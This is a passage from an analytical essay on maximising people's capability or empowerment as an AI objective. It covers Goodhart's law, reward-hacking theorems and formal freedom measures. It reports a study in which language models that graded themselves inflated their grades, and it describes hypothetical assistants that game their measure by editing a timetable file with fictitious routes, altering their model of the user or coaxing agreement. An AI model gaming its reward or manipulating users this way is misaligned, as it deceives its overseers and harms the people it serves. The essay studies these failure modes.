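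### Language models that grade themselves

An agent that reports its own score needs little ingenuity to tamper with it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. They used an outside score, such as a summary's overlap with a reference summary, as the measure of true performance.

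The experiment had three conditions, each with 500 rounds of training. In the control condition, the outside score was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best policy in the last condition. With discount factor γ, a model that always awards itself 1 collects 1 / (1 − γ). If it grades one answer honestly and receives r < 1, it can collect at most r + γ / (1 − γ). Grading honestly therefore lowers its total by at least 1 − r each time.

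The models moved towards this policy. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the selfgrade condition, while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model could tamper and learn at the same time.

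In the honest condition, where the models gained nothing from a high grade, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. That leaves roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 for the effect of letting the grade set the reward. On the other two tasks, which have clear right answers, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

These models are small by current standards, and they could tamper only by writing down a high number. Separating the grade from the reward removed the immediate incentive to do so. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because high grades could also influence whether people trust it or use it.

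### Inflating someone's options

A capability assistant offers more opportunities for tampering, because its score depends on many things that never happen. Maria's four reliable buses gave her 2 bits of empowerment or goal-attainment power. Suppose her assistant calculates this figure from a timetable file and tampers with that input by adding twelve routes that don't exist. The file now lists sixteen destinations, and the score rises to 4 bits.

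The agent could also change the function by listing each beach on the coast as a separate goal. Or it could delete from its model of Maria the fact that she sometimes boards the wrong bus. Her calculated goal-attainment power would rise, but she would still do so as often as before. It could also ask her whether she could manage the walk up from the hills stop, in a tone that made it awkward to say "no", and record her polite "yes".

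Judging plans by the present objective would prevent some of this. Heitzig and Potham's proposed system receives no reward from outside. It calculates people's power from a model of the world and favours actions whose predicted results score well. If the model represents the timetable separately from the buses, it will predict that Maria can still reach only four places after someone edits the file, so the plan to add imaginary routes will not score any higher.

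The assumption of accuracy goes further, and rules out every such gain by definition. Write M(s) for the score in a situation s and T(s) for the person's true capability there, so that accuracy means M(s) = T(s) in every situation the agent could bring about. If an action changes the situation from s to s′, then

M(s′) − M(s) = T(s′) − T(s)

Imaginary routes leave T unchanged, so they cannot raise M. The situation after the tampering is one the agent could bring about, so a measure that such tampering can inflate was never accurate.

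This is an assumption about the measure and doesn't show engineers how to build one. They could isolate or encrypt the process that computes the score, but Everitt and colleagues doubt these defences would hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### How much accuracy demands

The agent's model of the world can be wrong in the agent's favour even without tampering. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the model, deciding how finely it divides the world, or choosing the possible goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. They call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach, meaning deliberate attempts to make it fail.

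Wishful estimates can easily arise even when the assistant interferes with nothing. Suppose it compares 20 flats for Maria, each of which would give her 3 bits. Its estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount, spread evenly between half a bit too low and half a bit too high. The largest of 20 such errors averages −0.5 + 20/21, or about 0.45. The assistant picks the flat with the highest estimate, so it expects about 3.45 bits, 0.45 more than the flat would give her.

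Training could make the problem worse. If designers trained a single network both to predict what Maria can do and to make the predicted figure high, it would have much the same problem as the self-grading models. They could instead train the model of the world only to predict accurately. But few predictions about what Maria can do get tested, because she takes only one bus each Sunday. If she never goes to the coast, nothing she does will reveal that the company has withdrawn the coast bus. Scoring beliefs instead of camera images doesn't help here, because that method relies on observations that sometimes reveal the truth.

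Some predictions also affect the thing they predict. If the assistant tells Maria that the hills are too hard for her, she may never try them. Heitzig and Potham consider such predictions unavoidable when a system uses its model to make decisions. They suggest asking the model counterfactual questions as a possible remedy.

A perfectly accurate measure would give no credit for altered scores, imaginary buses, flattering assumptions or coaxed answers, and it would correct the innocent errors in the estimates for the 20 flats. But it would still give full credit for anything that really makes people more capable, by whatever means. For example, Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about one another where correct beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. An accurate measure would count this deception as an improvement because it would raise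 people's true power.

The flat beside the station is another such case, since Maria really can reach more places from there. The hungry rat on Olds's platform is also one. The food was a short way further along the arm, and the rat could reach the same number of places whether the current was on or off.

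## The argument that accuracy is not enough

Maria's move to the flat beside the station made her more capable and lonelier, and her assistant measured her capability correctly. One such case could just be bad luck. The general argument that accuracy leaves the problem in place has four premises:

1. People value capability at least partly for the sake of other goods.
2. Among the situations an agent could bring about, some offer more capability but less of those goods than others do.
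3. An agent that maximises capability strongly enough finds such situations and brings them about.
4. An accurate measure does nothing to prevent this.

If all four premises are true, an agent can maximise an accurate measure and still leave people with less of what they wanted capability for. The third premise is the hardest to support, because a maximiser looks for the most capability and ignores the goods, which could be high, low or average where capability is highest.

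### Ann's two menus

Ann has one free evening a week, and her assistant can buy her a year's pass to one of two arts centres. Centre A runs eight evening classes, each worth 1 to Ann on a scale of how much good it would do her. Centre B runs four different classes. Three are worth 1 each, and the fourth, a choir she has wanted to join for years, is worth 10.

All the classes really run and Ann could really attend any of them, so the assistant can count her options exactly. The other measures of capability also favour centre A:

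| Measure, for a single evening | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable options | 8 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-attainment power | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainable utility, averaged over evenly spread values | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Effective empowerment | 3 bits | about 0.005 bits |
| Worth to Ann of the class she would choose | 1 | 10 |

The gap is widest for effective empowerment, which depends on how Ann behaves. She has no favourite at centre A and spreads her evenings over all eight classes, but at centre B she nearly always chooses the choir. If the probability of her choosing a class rises exponentially with its worth, she misses the choir about one evening in 2,700, so her choices there carry almost no information. An assistant maximising any of these measures buys the pass to centre A, and Ann gets a value of 1 a week instead of 10.

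Sen would object that this kind of counting misjudges Ann's capability, and that an assistant which gave the choir its proper weight would choose centre B. The fourth premise is too strong on his value-laden notion of capability, though the assistant would then have to know what Ann values. The premise is true almost by definition if capability is understood neutrally. Accuracy only ensures that the score matches capability, whatever that capability is good for, and a less accurate count would sometimes have picked centre B by mistake.

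Another objection is that Ann should choose the pass herself. Until the assistant buys one, all twelve classes are open to her, which gives her log2 12, or about 3.58 bits. A maximiser therefore has a reason to leave the purchase to her. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to make a system communicate well and follow orders, so Ann could tell it to buy the pass to centre B. This is a good answer when the assistant can wait for instructions, but it fails if the passes sell out while Ann is asleep, or if the assistant makes more small decisions on her behalf than she can review.

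Having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct people who want children. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives this example and describes the problem as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, since pursuing one goal often limits a person's capacity to pursue others.

### Right on average

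If nobody knows what any of the classes is worth to Ann, we can treat each value as an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, as with Maria's bus destinations. The best of k draws averages k/(k + 1), so she can expect the best class to be worth 8/9 at centre A and 4/5 at centre B. Counting options then gives the right answer on average.

Each of the twelve classes is equally likely to be the best, so the best class is at centre A with probability 8/12. An assistant that counts options therefore picks the wrong centre one time in three. When the values are evenly spread, these mistakes are small, and Ann loses about 0.10 on average from each.

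Ann loses more from the assistant's mistakes if a few options are worth far more than the rest. Suppose every class is worth at least 1, and the probability that a class is worth more than x is 1/x². An average class is then worth 2. Centre A is still the better choice, because its best class is worth 5.1 on average, compared with 3.7 at centre B. The assistant is still wrong one time in three, but when it is wrong, Ann now loses about 3.3 on average, more than an average class is worth. Many people's lives are probably more like this than like the even spread, with one marriage, friendship or vocation mattering more than dozens of other things they could do.

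Both calculations assume that an option's value does not depend on how many other options there are. This is reasonable when an assistant chooses between existing menus, but less so when it builds the menu, because the easiest options to add may be the least valuable.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a more general result of this type for effective empowerment. Let E be a person's effective empowerment, and let J be the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the horizon is long enough, then

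√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β describes how consistently the person chooses well. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value to the person. Rearranging the formula gives a floor under the average reward:

J ≥ (e / β) × √E

For a person with β = 5, an effective empowerment of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54. Half as much empowerment guarantees at least 0.38.

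The theorem assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states of the world. It also assumes that every state is reachable. The proof then has two main steps:

1. In the distant future, the state of the world no longer depends directly on what the person does today. The remaining connection is the goal, which shapes both today's action and the later ones. Today's action therefore cannot carry more information about the distant future than it carries about the goal.
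2. Actions carry much information about a goal only if the goal makes some actions clearly better than others. For someone who chooses with consistency β, that information is at most the square of (β / e) × J.

High effective empowerment is therefore possible only if the person's actions earn a good deal of reward, averaged over the possible goals.

This gives mathematical support to the hope that capability tracks the goods for which it is a proxy, but a rise in capability may not help a particular person. Suppose Ann could have any of 100 goals. At present she has a 90% chance of attaining one of them and a 50% chance of attaining each of the others. An assistant raises her chance for each of those 99 to 60% and makes the first goal impossible. Her average chance across the 100 goals rises from 50.4% to 59.4%. But if the first goal is the one she has, her chance of attaining it has fallen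 from 90% to zero.

The average would describe Ann better if her goals kept changing and ranged over the whole list. In the paper, the distribution can also represent a population of people with different goals. In that case the assistant fails a person with an unusual goal every time, so that person gets no good results to offset the bad ones. If goals are not evenly spread, the proof needs a correction term, according to the paper, that favours the states more likely to matter. Supplying that term requires some knowledge of what people want.

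The floor also means that someone with high effective empowerment must be doing well on average, but someone with hardly any may be doing well too. Ann at centre B, for example, scores almost nothing because she sings every week. The theorem doesn't rule out a maximiser moving her to a situation with a higher score and less reward, as long as the reward stays above the floor.

The assumption that every state is reachable also matters. If a person could always return to any earlier state, an assistant's mistakes would be temporary. But Ann's choir might disband or she might lose her voice, and no later increase in her options would bring either back.

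### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Universities, for example, have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

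Goodhart's law usually comes up when someone cannot measure what they care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer can observe only part of what a worker does and so rewards that part. If the capability measure is accurate, the law can apply only to the link between capability and the goods. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its connection with a goal, and each has a counterpart in the link between capability and the goods.

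**Regressional** failure occurs in the simplest model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for high noise. With an accurate measure, the "noise" is the part of a person's capability that does them no good. If this part varies as much as the useful part, a flat that scores 2 bits above average is on average only 1 bit's worth better for Maria. This effect makes gains smaller than they look but doesn't turn them into losses, because the useful part still rises with the score.

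In an **extremal** failure, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Evidence about capability and well-being comes from people with an ordinary range of options. Going from two evening classes to eight is probably good for Ann, but this is poor evidence that going from eight to eight million would be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data. The problem doesn't affect typical outcomes, but optimising too hard leads to atypical ones.

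Of the four kinds of failure, the **causal** kind is the clearest case of one that accuracy cannot fix. Capable people may tend to do well because something else, such as good health, makes them both capable and happy. An assistant that raises their capability another way, say by moving them next to a station, does not give them better health. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure needs no uncertainty or misunderstanding, because the intervention itself changes the relationship between capability and doing well. Their example is a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that the wind changes.

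In **adversarial** proxy failure, other people may exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If assistants chose gym memberships by how many options each one opened up, a gym chain could attract them by adding forty distant branches that hardly anybody would visit. An accurate measure would count all forty, because members could use them.

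The damage depends on the size of the largest gaps between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of these gaps, and that a long tail makes harm more likely. Empowerment can have very large gaps. The board of useless switches, which blocked every goal and still raised a person's empowerment, could add one bit for each switch, and the designer could add any number of switches.

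### Proxies that no one can game

A designer might hope to find a proxy that still serves its purpose however much it is optimised. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy and a true reward are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises one while lowering the other.

Their main theorem is that if an agent can choose from all policies, including those that randomise, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. Suppose Ann's assistant has three plans:

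- Buy nothing, which gives her 0 bits and is worth 0 to her.
- Buy a basic pass, which gives her 2 bits and is worth 9.
- Buy a full pass, which gives her 3 bits and is worth 10.

The three plans rank in the same order by capability and by worth. But suppose the assistant can also randomise, buying the full pass with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Ann's expected capability is then 2.4 bits, more than the basic pass gives her, but the expected worth is only 8. A gamble like this exists unless worth rises in exact proportion to capability. Considering only policies that come close to the maximum doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to them, however narrow the margin.

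The theorem covers finite environments and objectives that add up a fixed score for each state and action. Not all capability objectives have this form. For example, Heitzig and Potham design their long-term score to be averse to risk, so it would rate the gamble on Ann's pass lower. If an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true objective does. However, the result gives no reason to think that capability is such a proxy.

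Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to their owner, and a cleaning robot earns one point per room. Cleaning more rooms is then always better for the owner, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will still prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. Ann's case has much the same structure. Counting is a safe proxy when the things counted are of similar enough value that none outweighs several others.

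Skalse and colleagues also report an experiment in which Pan and colleagues hand-built faulty rewards for several simulated environments. Optimising these rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. None of the rewards measured capability, so the experiment is little evidence of how often a capability assistant would fail, but it shows that ordinary training can lead to such failures without anyone steering it towards them.

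*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition of an unhackable proxy is far too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the alternative, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy counts as hackable only if maximising it produces less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition makes it harder for a critic to show that capability is a hackable proxy. If the reference is life without an assistant, Ann goes from no class to a class worth 1, so she has missed an opportunity but lost nothing. Maria ended up worse off than she began, so her case meets the definition, provided that capability and the goods are correlated in ordinary life.

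### What a maximiser takes from everything else

The theorem about gambles shows that a conflict exists somewhere, but gives no reason to expect one where capability is highest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives such a reason. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources. The agent's objective includes only some of those attributes.

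Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The designers ask the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues because its own score is still rising. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

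Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They add that this may not be bad in itself, but it is disastrous under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Any incomplete objective then eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. The first condition is likely to hold when each attribute brings less benefit, or becomes harder to increase, the more of it there already is.

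Gaining capability takes time, money and space that people also need for company, rest and a settled home. Maria's assistant spent her housing budget on extending her reach, which meant living farther from her sister. An agent that maximises capability has no reason to stop when a little more reach is worth less than the company lost to get it.

The comparison with a capability assistant is imperfect in two ways, and both favour the assistant. First, a measure of capability takes some account of company, because being able to spend the afternoon with her sister is one of the things Maria can do. If the assistant destroyed that possibility, her score would fall a little, though the measure may give seeing her sister no more weight than a trip to the market. Second, the person in the model can change the world only through the agent, whereas Maria can use her new capability to repair what the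 assistant damaged, for instance by taking the train to her sister's more often or by moving back. So the theorem is most worrying for goods that people cannot recover by using their options, such as a friendship that has lapsed or years that have passed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the gains are real if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its current level. Maria's assistant could then find her cheaper tickets but not a new flat. They concede that this is difficult in practice because the list of attributes to protect is long and nobody knows all of it.

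### Freedom as a good in itself

Sen disputes the first premise. Suppose Ann has the pass to centre B and goes to the choir every week, and the centre then cancels its other three classes. She still sings, and she enjoys her evenings just as much. She has lost nothing on a view that values options only for what people get from them, but Sen thinks she has lost something. Singing when she could have done pottery is different from singing because nothing else is on, just as fasting is different from starving. If he is right, freedom is one of the underlying goods, and an assistant that enlarges Ann's freedom has already done her some good, whatever she chooses.

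This limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because the premise is only that people value capability *partly* for other goods. Suppose each bit of freedom is worth w to Ann in itself. Centre A is worth 1 + 3w and centre B is worth 10 + 2w, so centre A is better only if w is greater than 9, which is almost as much as the choir is worth to her.

The freedom to leave a job, a marriage or a country may be worth a great deal even to people who never use it, but that is hard to believe of the freedom to take evening classes. The value of freedom in itself therefore seems to depend on which freedom it is, and a count of bits does not distinguish between leaving a country and taking up pottery. To refute the first premise outright, someone would have to hold that freedom is the only good, which Sen does not.

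### Whether long-run goals converge

Jacob Cannell, who argued that a safe AI need only empower people, accepts that capability is a means to other ends, but denies that capability and those ends diverge in the long run. In his view, the further ahead people with different aims plan, the more similar their best plans become, until nearly all follow the same path towards greater power. He concludes that empowerment is the proxy least open to Goodhart's law, because it estimates the path on which almost any reasonable set of values converges. He also expects people's values to change unpredictably, so an AI that modelled them in detail would accumulate errors, whereas power would remain useful whatever the values became.

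If he is right, the third premise fails for an agent that looks far enough ahead. In Ann's example, a longer horizon favours centre A only if its larger menu leads to something better, because 10 a week remains ten times as much as 1 a week however many weeks she attends. Suppose that going to centre A for a year would get Ann into any class in the city, including one worth 12 to her. The total value of choosing centre A would then overtake that of centre B after five and a half years, so centre B is better over a horizon of two years, but centre A is much better over twenty.

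Cannell's claim is therefore most convincing for capability that people can later exchange for what they want, such as money or general education, and less convincing for goods that are available only for a time. If the choir disbands next year, someone who is free to join any class in the city will still be unable to join it. Mortality also limits how far ahead people can sensibly look, as Cannell grants. He expects fuller convergence for people who have overcome ageing and death.

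Even where people's plans converge on gaining power, each plan eventually uses that power for something else. An agent that maximises power alone has no reason to reach that stage and may prefer options that are never used. It might also raise the score by changing what the person wants. Cannell agrees that such an agent would always favour long-term power over a short-term pleasure, such as an expensive meal. To correct this, he proposes combining empowerment with a learned model of people's short-term values, which would have to include Ann's wish to sing.

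## Options that count but are not worth having

The eight classes at centre A were all worth attending, even if none meant as much to Ann as the choir. But an assistant that earns credit for every option could add a class that repeats one already on offer, or one that nobody would attend. Whether such classes make Ann freer depends on what an option must be like to add to someone's freedom.

The philosopher Ian Carter holds that freedom has value regardless of how much the particular options are worth, so even a poor option might contribute something. Pellegrino, in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, replies that freedom lets other things have value but adds none of its own. For instance, a forced apology means little. On this view, the freedom to withhold the apology matters, but adding more ways to be rude would not make the apology better.

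### Three axioms that lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. A menu here is a set of options from which a person picks one. They proposed three axioms:

- No choice: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only go to the coast is exactly as free as someone who can only go to the dentist.
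- More is better: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

The no-choice axiom sounds odd, but it can be defended. A person with one option has no choice, and it is hard to see how one such person could have more freedom of choice than another. Yet the three axioms together allow only one ranking, in which a longer menu always offers more freedom and menus of equal length tie. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle".

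The proof is short. Suppose one menu offers the coast and the market, and another offers the hills and the village.

1. By the no-choice axiom, the coast alone ties with the hills alone. Adding the market to both preserves the tie, so coast and market tie with hills and market.
2. The market alone also ties with the village alone. Adding the hills to both shows that hills and market tie with hills and village.
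3. The two original menus therefore tie. Swapping one option at a time in this way works for any two menus of equal length.
4. Coast and market together beat the coast alone. Adding the hills to both shows that a menu of three beats a menu of two, and so on upwards. Since menus of equal length tie, every longer menu beats every shorter one.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which of them the result depends on. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, the only alternative to counting is a ranking on which all menus tie. If independence also covers only adding options, not removing them, a few more rankings become possible, which count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. A limit would be useful to a designer, because an assistant with a limit of ten gains nothing from an eleventh option,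 but any ten options would reach the limit, even if none were worth having.

So the theorem depends mostly on the no-choice axiom, which makes all options interchangeable before they are counted. Foster takes the theorem to show how little anyone can say about freedom when they know nothing about the quality of the options. He adds that once a person's preferences are available, supporters of the axiom have to explain why they would ignore them. An assistant that knows nothing about anyone's aims lacks information about the quality of their options because its designers built it that way.

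### Dreadful evenings and duplicate trains

Foster adapts an example from Sen that compares a menu of great, terrific and wonderful options with a menu of bad, awful and dismal ones. For Ann's free evening, the first menu might contain the choir, a concert and dinner with an old friend, and the second might contain root-canal treatment, a police cell and a freezing car park. If we measure the menus by counting their options, they are equal. If an assistant then adds an evening in a queue at the tax office to the second menu, it scores higher than the first, by four to three.

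A defender of counting could answer that it measures only how much freedom Ann has, not how much good that freedom does her. Sen himself separates these questions in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). The answer is fair if the ranking only describes her freedom. But an assistant uses its measure to decide what to do, so it treats more freedom as better.

A different problem is that near-duplicates count as much as distinct options. Suppose Maria can take a blue train to her sister's. The railway could add a red train at the same time and price, or a neighbour could lend her a car. By the no-choice axiom, having only the red train ranks equal to having only the car. By independence, the two still rank equal when the blue train is added to each. Yet only the car would let Maria do anything new, such as stay late or bring a chair home.

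If a new colour of train costs £100 and the use of a car costs £1,000, an assistant that maximises the number of options Maria has will spend £1,000 on ten colours of train. Counting her options accurately doesn't prevent this, because she really can ride in all ten. The trains harm her only by using up money that could have paid for the car.

Adding a very bad option to a menu can leave a person worse off. Foster reports the objection that Pattanaik and Xu assume people fully control their choices, so nobody gets an undesirable option by accident. At the opposite extreme, he considers a person whose mortal enemy picks from the menu, so a longer menu can only hurt that person. Most people are somewhere in between. A telephone menu that offers "cancel my pension" next to "check my pension" gives callers one more option, but some will press the wrong key.

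### Repairs and what they require

One fix is to reward the variety of options instead of their number. Foster mentions a spatial approach, based on the characteristics of options or the distances between them. In a simple version, the first option scores 1 and each later one adds its distance from the nearest option already on the menu. If any two colours of train are 0.01 apart and a train and a car are 0.6 apart, two trains of different colours score 1.01, ten score 1.09, and a train and a car score 1.6.

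But someone has to decide how different the options are from one another. An extra zero makes no difference in a train's number but a large difference in a dose of medicine, and an assistant can't tell which case it faces from the zero alone. Measuring variety also doesn't exclude dreadful options, and may favour them. For example, a choice of three good choirs offers less variety than a choice between a dentist's chair, a police cell and a car park.

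Another repair counts only options that a reasonable person might choose. This excludes the car park, but the result depends on who counts as reasonable. An assistant that judged by what most people do would rarely see anyone refuse a blood transfusion, so it might conclude that losing the right to refuse one does no harm. A Jehovah's Witness would disagree. If the designers instead count every option that somebody prefers, most of the padding counts again, since some people prefer red trains.

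A third approach values options as insurance against not knowing what one will want. Foster traces it to work by David Kreps and Kenneth Arrow. The measure takes the value of the best option on the menu for each taste the person might have, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each taste is. Average attainable utility has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes.

Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. One film has five more dance scenes than fight scenes and is worth 5 to her in a dancing mood and −5 in a fighting mood. Another has three more fights than dances and is worth −3 in a dancing mood and 3 in a fighting mood. A third has equal numbers and is worth 0 in either mood. If both moods are equally likely, each film alone has an average value of 0. The dance film and the fight film together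 are worth (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, because she can choose the one that suits her mood. Adding the balanced film gives her a third option but leaves the value at 4, since she would never pick it. A second copy of the dance film would also add nothing.

This measure therefore resists both dreadful options and duplicates, but it needs to know a good deal:

- It needs a list of possible tastes, how likely each one is, and how much each option is worth under it.
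- It needs to know when people decide. If Kamala had to book before she knew her mood, the balanced film would become useful, because it can't disappoint her as badly as either of the others.

When tastes are unknown, a measure that accounts for them can still reduce to counting options. Foster shows that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, and an option is worth the number of options it equals or beats, then the measure ranks menus purely by their length. An assistant that starts from these assumptions considers a person as likely to love freezing car parks as to love singing.

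### Lists of central capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities as the most important, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. She argues that everyone is entitled to at least a minimum of each.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds a formal model for AI from Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas. The model starts with the resources a person can get, her characteristics and the conditions of her society. Strong legs, for example, help her turn a two-storey house into safe shelter. A "pattern of use" converts resources into functionings, and her freedom is the set of all combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

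Two features of the model work against padding. First, it includes only functionings relevant to some plausible life plan the person might adopt, which leaves out the colour of the train. London and Heidari criticise an earlier model of assistance partly because a system could satisfy it by helping people with trivial goals. Second, they treat the basic minimum as a claim to function above a threshold in each area of life, and they reject the assumption that a single scale can measure all of them. If Maria had fallen below the minimum for company, an assistant could not make up for that with better transport.

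A list of thresholds gives an assistant little help in choosing between options that meet them all. If two flats both leave Maria with adequate health, company, leisure and the rest, she may still be much better off in one of them.

Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list and prefers to leave the choice to public reasoning. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, similarly proposes that a participatory and democratic process should settle how machine-learning systems use capability measures. That would give the result some legitimacy, but no public process could rule on every small decision a household assistant makes.

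The formal model is also not ready to serve as an objective. London and Heidari say they don't intend it for automated use and would expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tried. They offer it as a common vocabulary for experts in ethics and AI. Heitzig and Potham object that this kind of approach requires the AI system to understand meaning deeply, and that the list is difficult to compile.

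### The dilemma of weighting

Each repair relies on a judgement of worth, such as which differences matter, who is reasonable, which tastes are likely or which capabilities are central. Sen calls the problem of weighting capabilities "inescapably evaluational".

If a measure of capability ignores the value of options, an agent maximising it can raise its score by adding worthless ones. Designers could weight options by value, but the system would then need a standard for what is good, and they chose to maximise capability to avoid needing one.

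The best reply is that keeping out rubbish takes far less knowledge than working out what someone wants. Foster's treatment of Sen's example makes this precise. Assume only that everyone prefers each of the three excellent options to each of the three dreadful ones, with no information about how people rank the options within either group. Say that a menu "covers" an option if, whatever the person's tastes turn out to be, the menu contains something at least as good. Foster's score is the number of options covered:

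| Menu | Plain count | Options covered, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Three dreadful options | 3 | 3 |
| One excellent option | 1 | 4 |
| One excellent and three dreadful options | 4 | 4 |
| Three excellent options | 3 | 6 |

One excellent option now counts for more than all the dreadful ones together, and adding dreadful options to it gains nothing. The assistant doesn't have to know whether Ann prefers the choir or the concert, because she will make that choice herself. The knowledge it does need is easier to get than a person's goal at a given moment, since almost everyone dislikes freezing car parks and will go on disliking them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could draw its set of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data on any individual.

 

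Rough knowledge works less well against duplicates. If everyone is indifferent between a blue train and a red one, the blue train covers the red one, so adding the red train gains nothing. But the blue train then covers two options while a car covers one, so the score favours the train only because trains come in two colours.

Small errors can also add up. Foster notes that without the no-choice axiom, a measure could give each option its own weight and sum the weights. Suppose the choir has a weight of 10, and the assistant mistakenly gives a worthless option a weight of 0.01 instead of zero. A thousand such options would then count for as much as the choir. A limit on the count would prevent this, and so would a measure like Kreps's, based only on the best option for each taste.

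Rough knowledge helps least with options that are decent but unimportant. Someone relying on common sense would count all twelve of Ann's evening classes as decent, so centre A would still win by eight to four. They would need to know Ann herself to understand what the choir means to her.

### Treating all goals alike

Goal-attainment power has the same weakness, because Heitzig and Potham's axiom that the names of the goals make no difference works much like the no-choice axiom. If Ann can be sure of attaining whichever goal she picks, a menu of three excellent evenings and a menu of three dreadful ones each give her 1.58 bits. Adding the queue at the tax office to the dreadful menu raises it to 2 bits.

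The measure gives extra weight to reliability, which can make this worse. Suppose Ann has a 60% chance of getting into the choir if she tries, and an 80% chance of getting into the pottery class. With ζ = 2, her power depends on the sum of the squares, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the assistant lowers her chance at the choir by ten percentage points and raises her chance at pottery by the same amount, the sum becomes 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06. Her power rises even though the choir is worth ten times as much to her.

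Unlike a plain count, goal-attainment power does limit the length of menus, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their system would offer about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where β is again the person's consistency in choosing. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. By the same model, however, someone facing 19 options ends up with the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 87% for a menu of four. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.6. The limit keeps menus from growing forever, but it takes effect late and doesn't improve what is on them.

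Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the system starts without knowing people's goals, forms beliefs about them from observation, and weights each goal by its probability. This would help Ann. If the system divides the remaining probability evenly among the other eleven classes, it prefers centre B once it gives the choir a probability above 5/16 (about 31%), even if it doesn't know that the choir is worth ten times as much as pottery.

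A goal can be rare and still matter a great deal. On any given day hardly anyone wants to call an ambulance or leave a violent partner, so a system that weighted goals only by their probability would give almost no weight to being able to do either.

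## Options that are kept and never used

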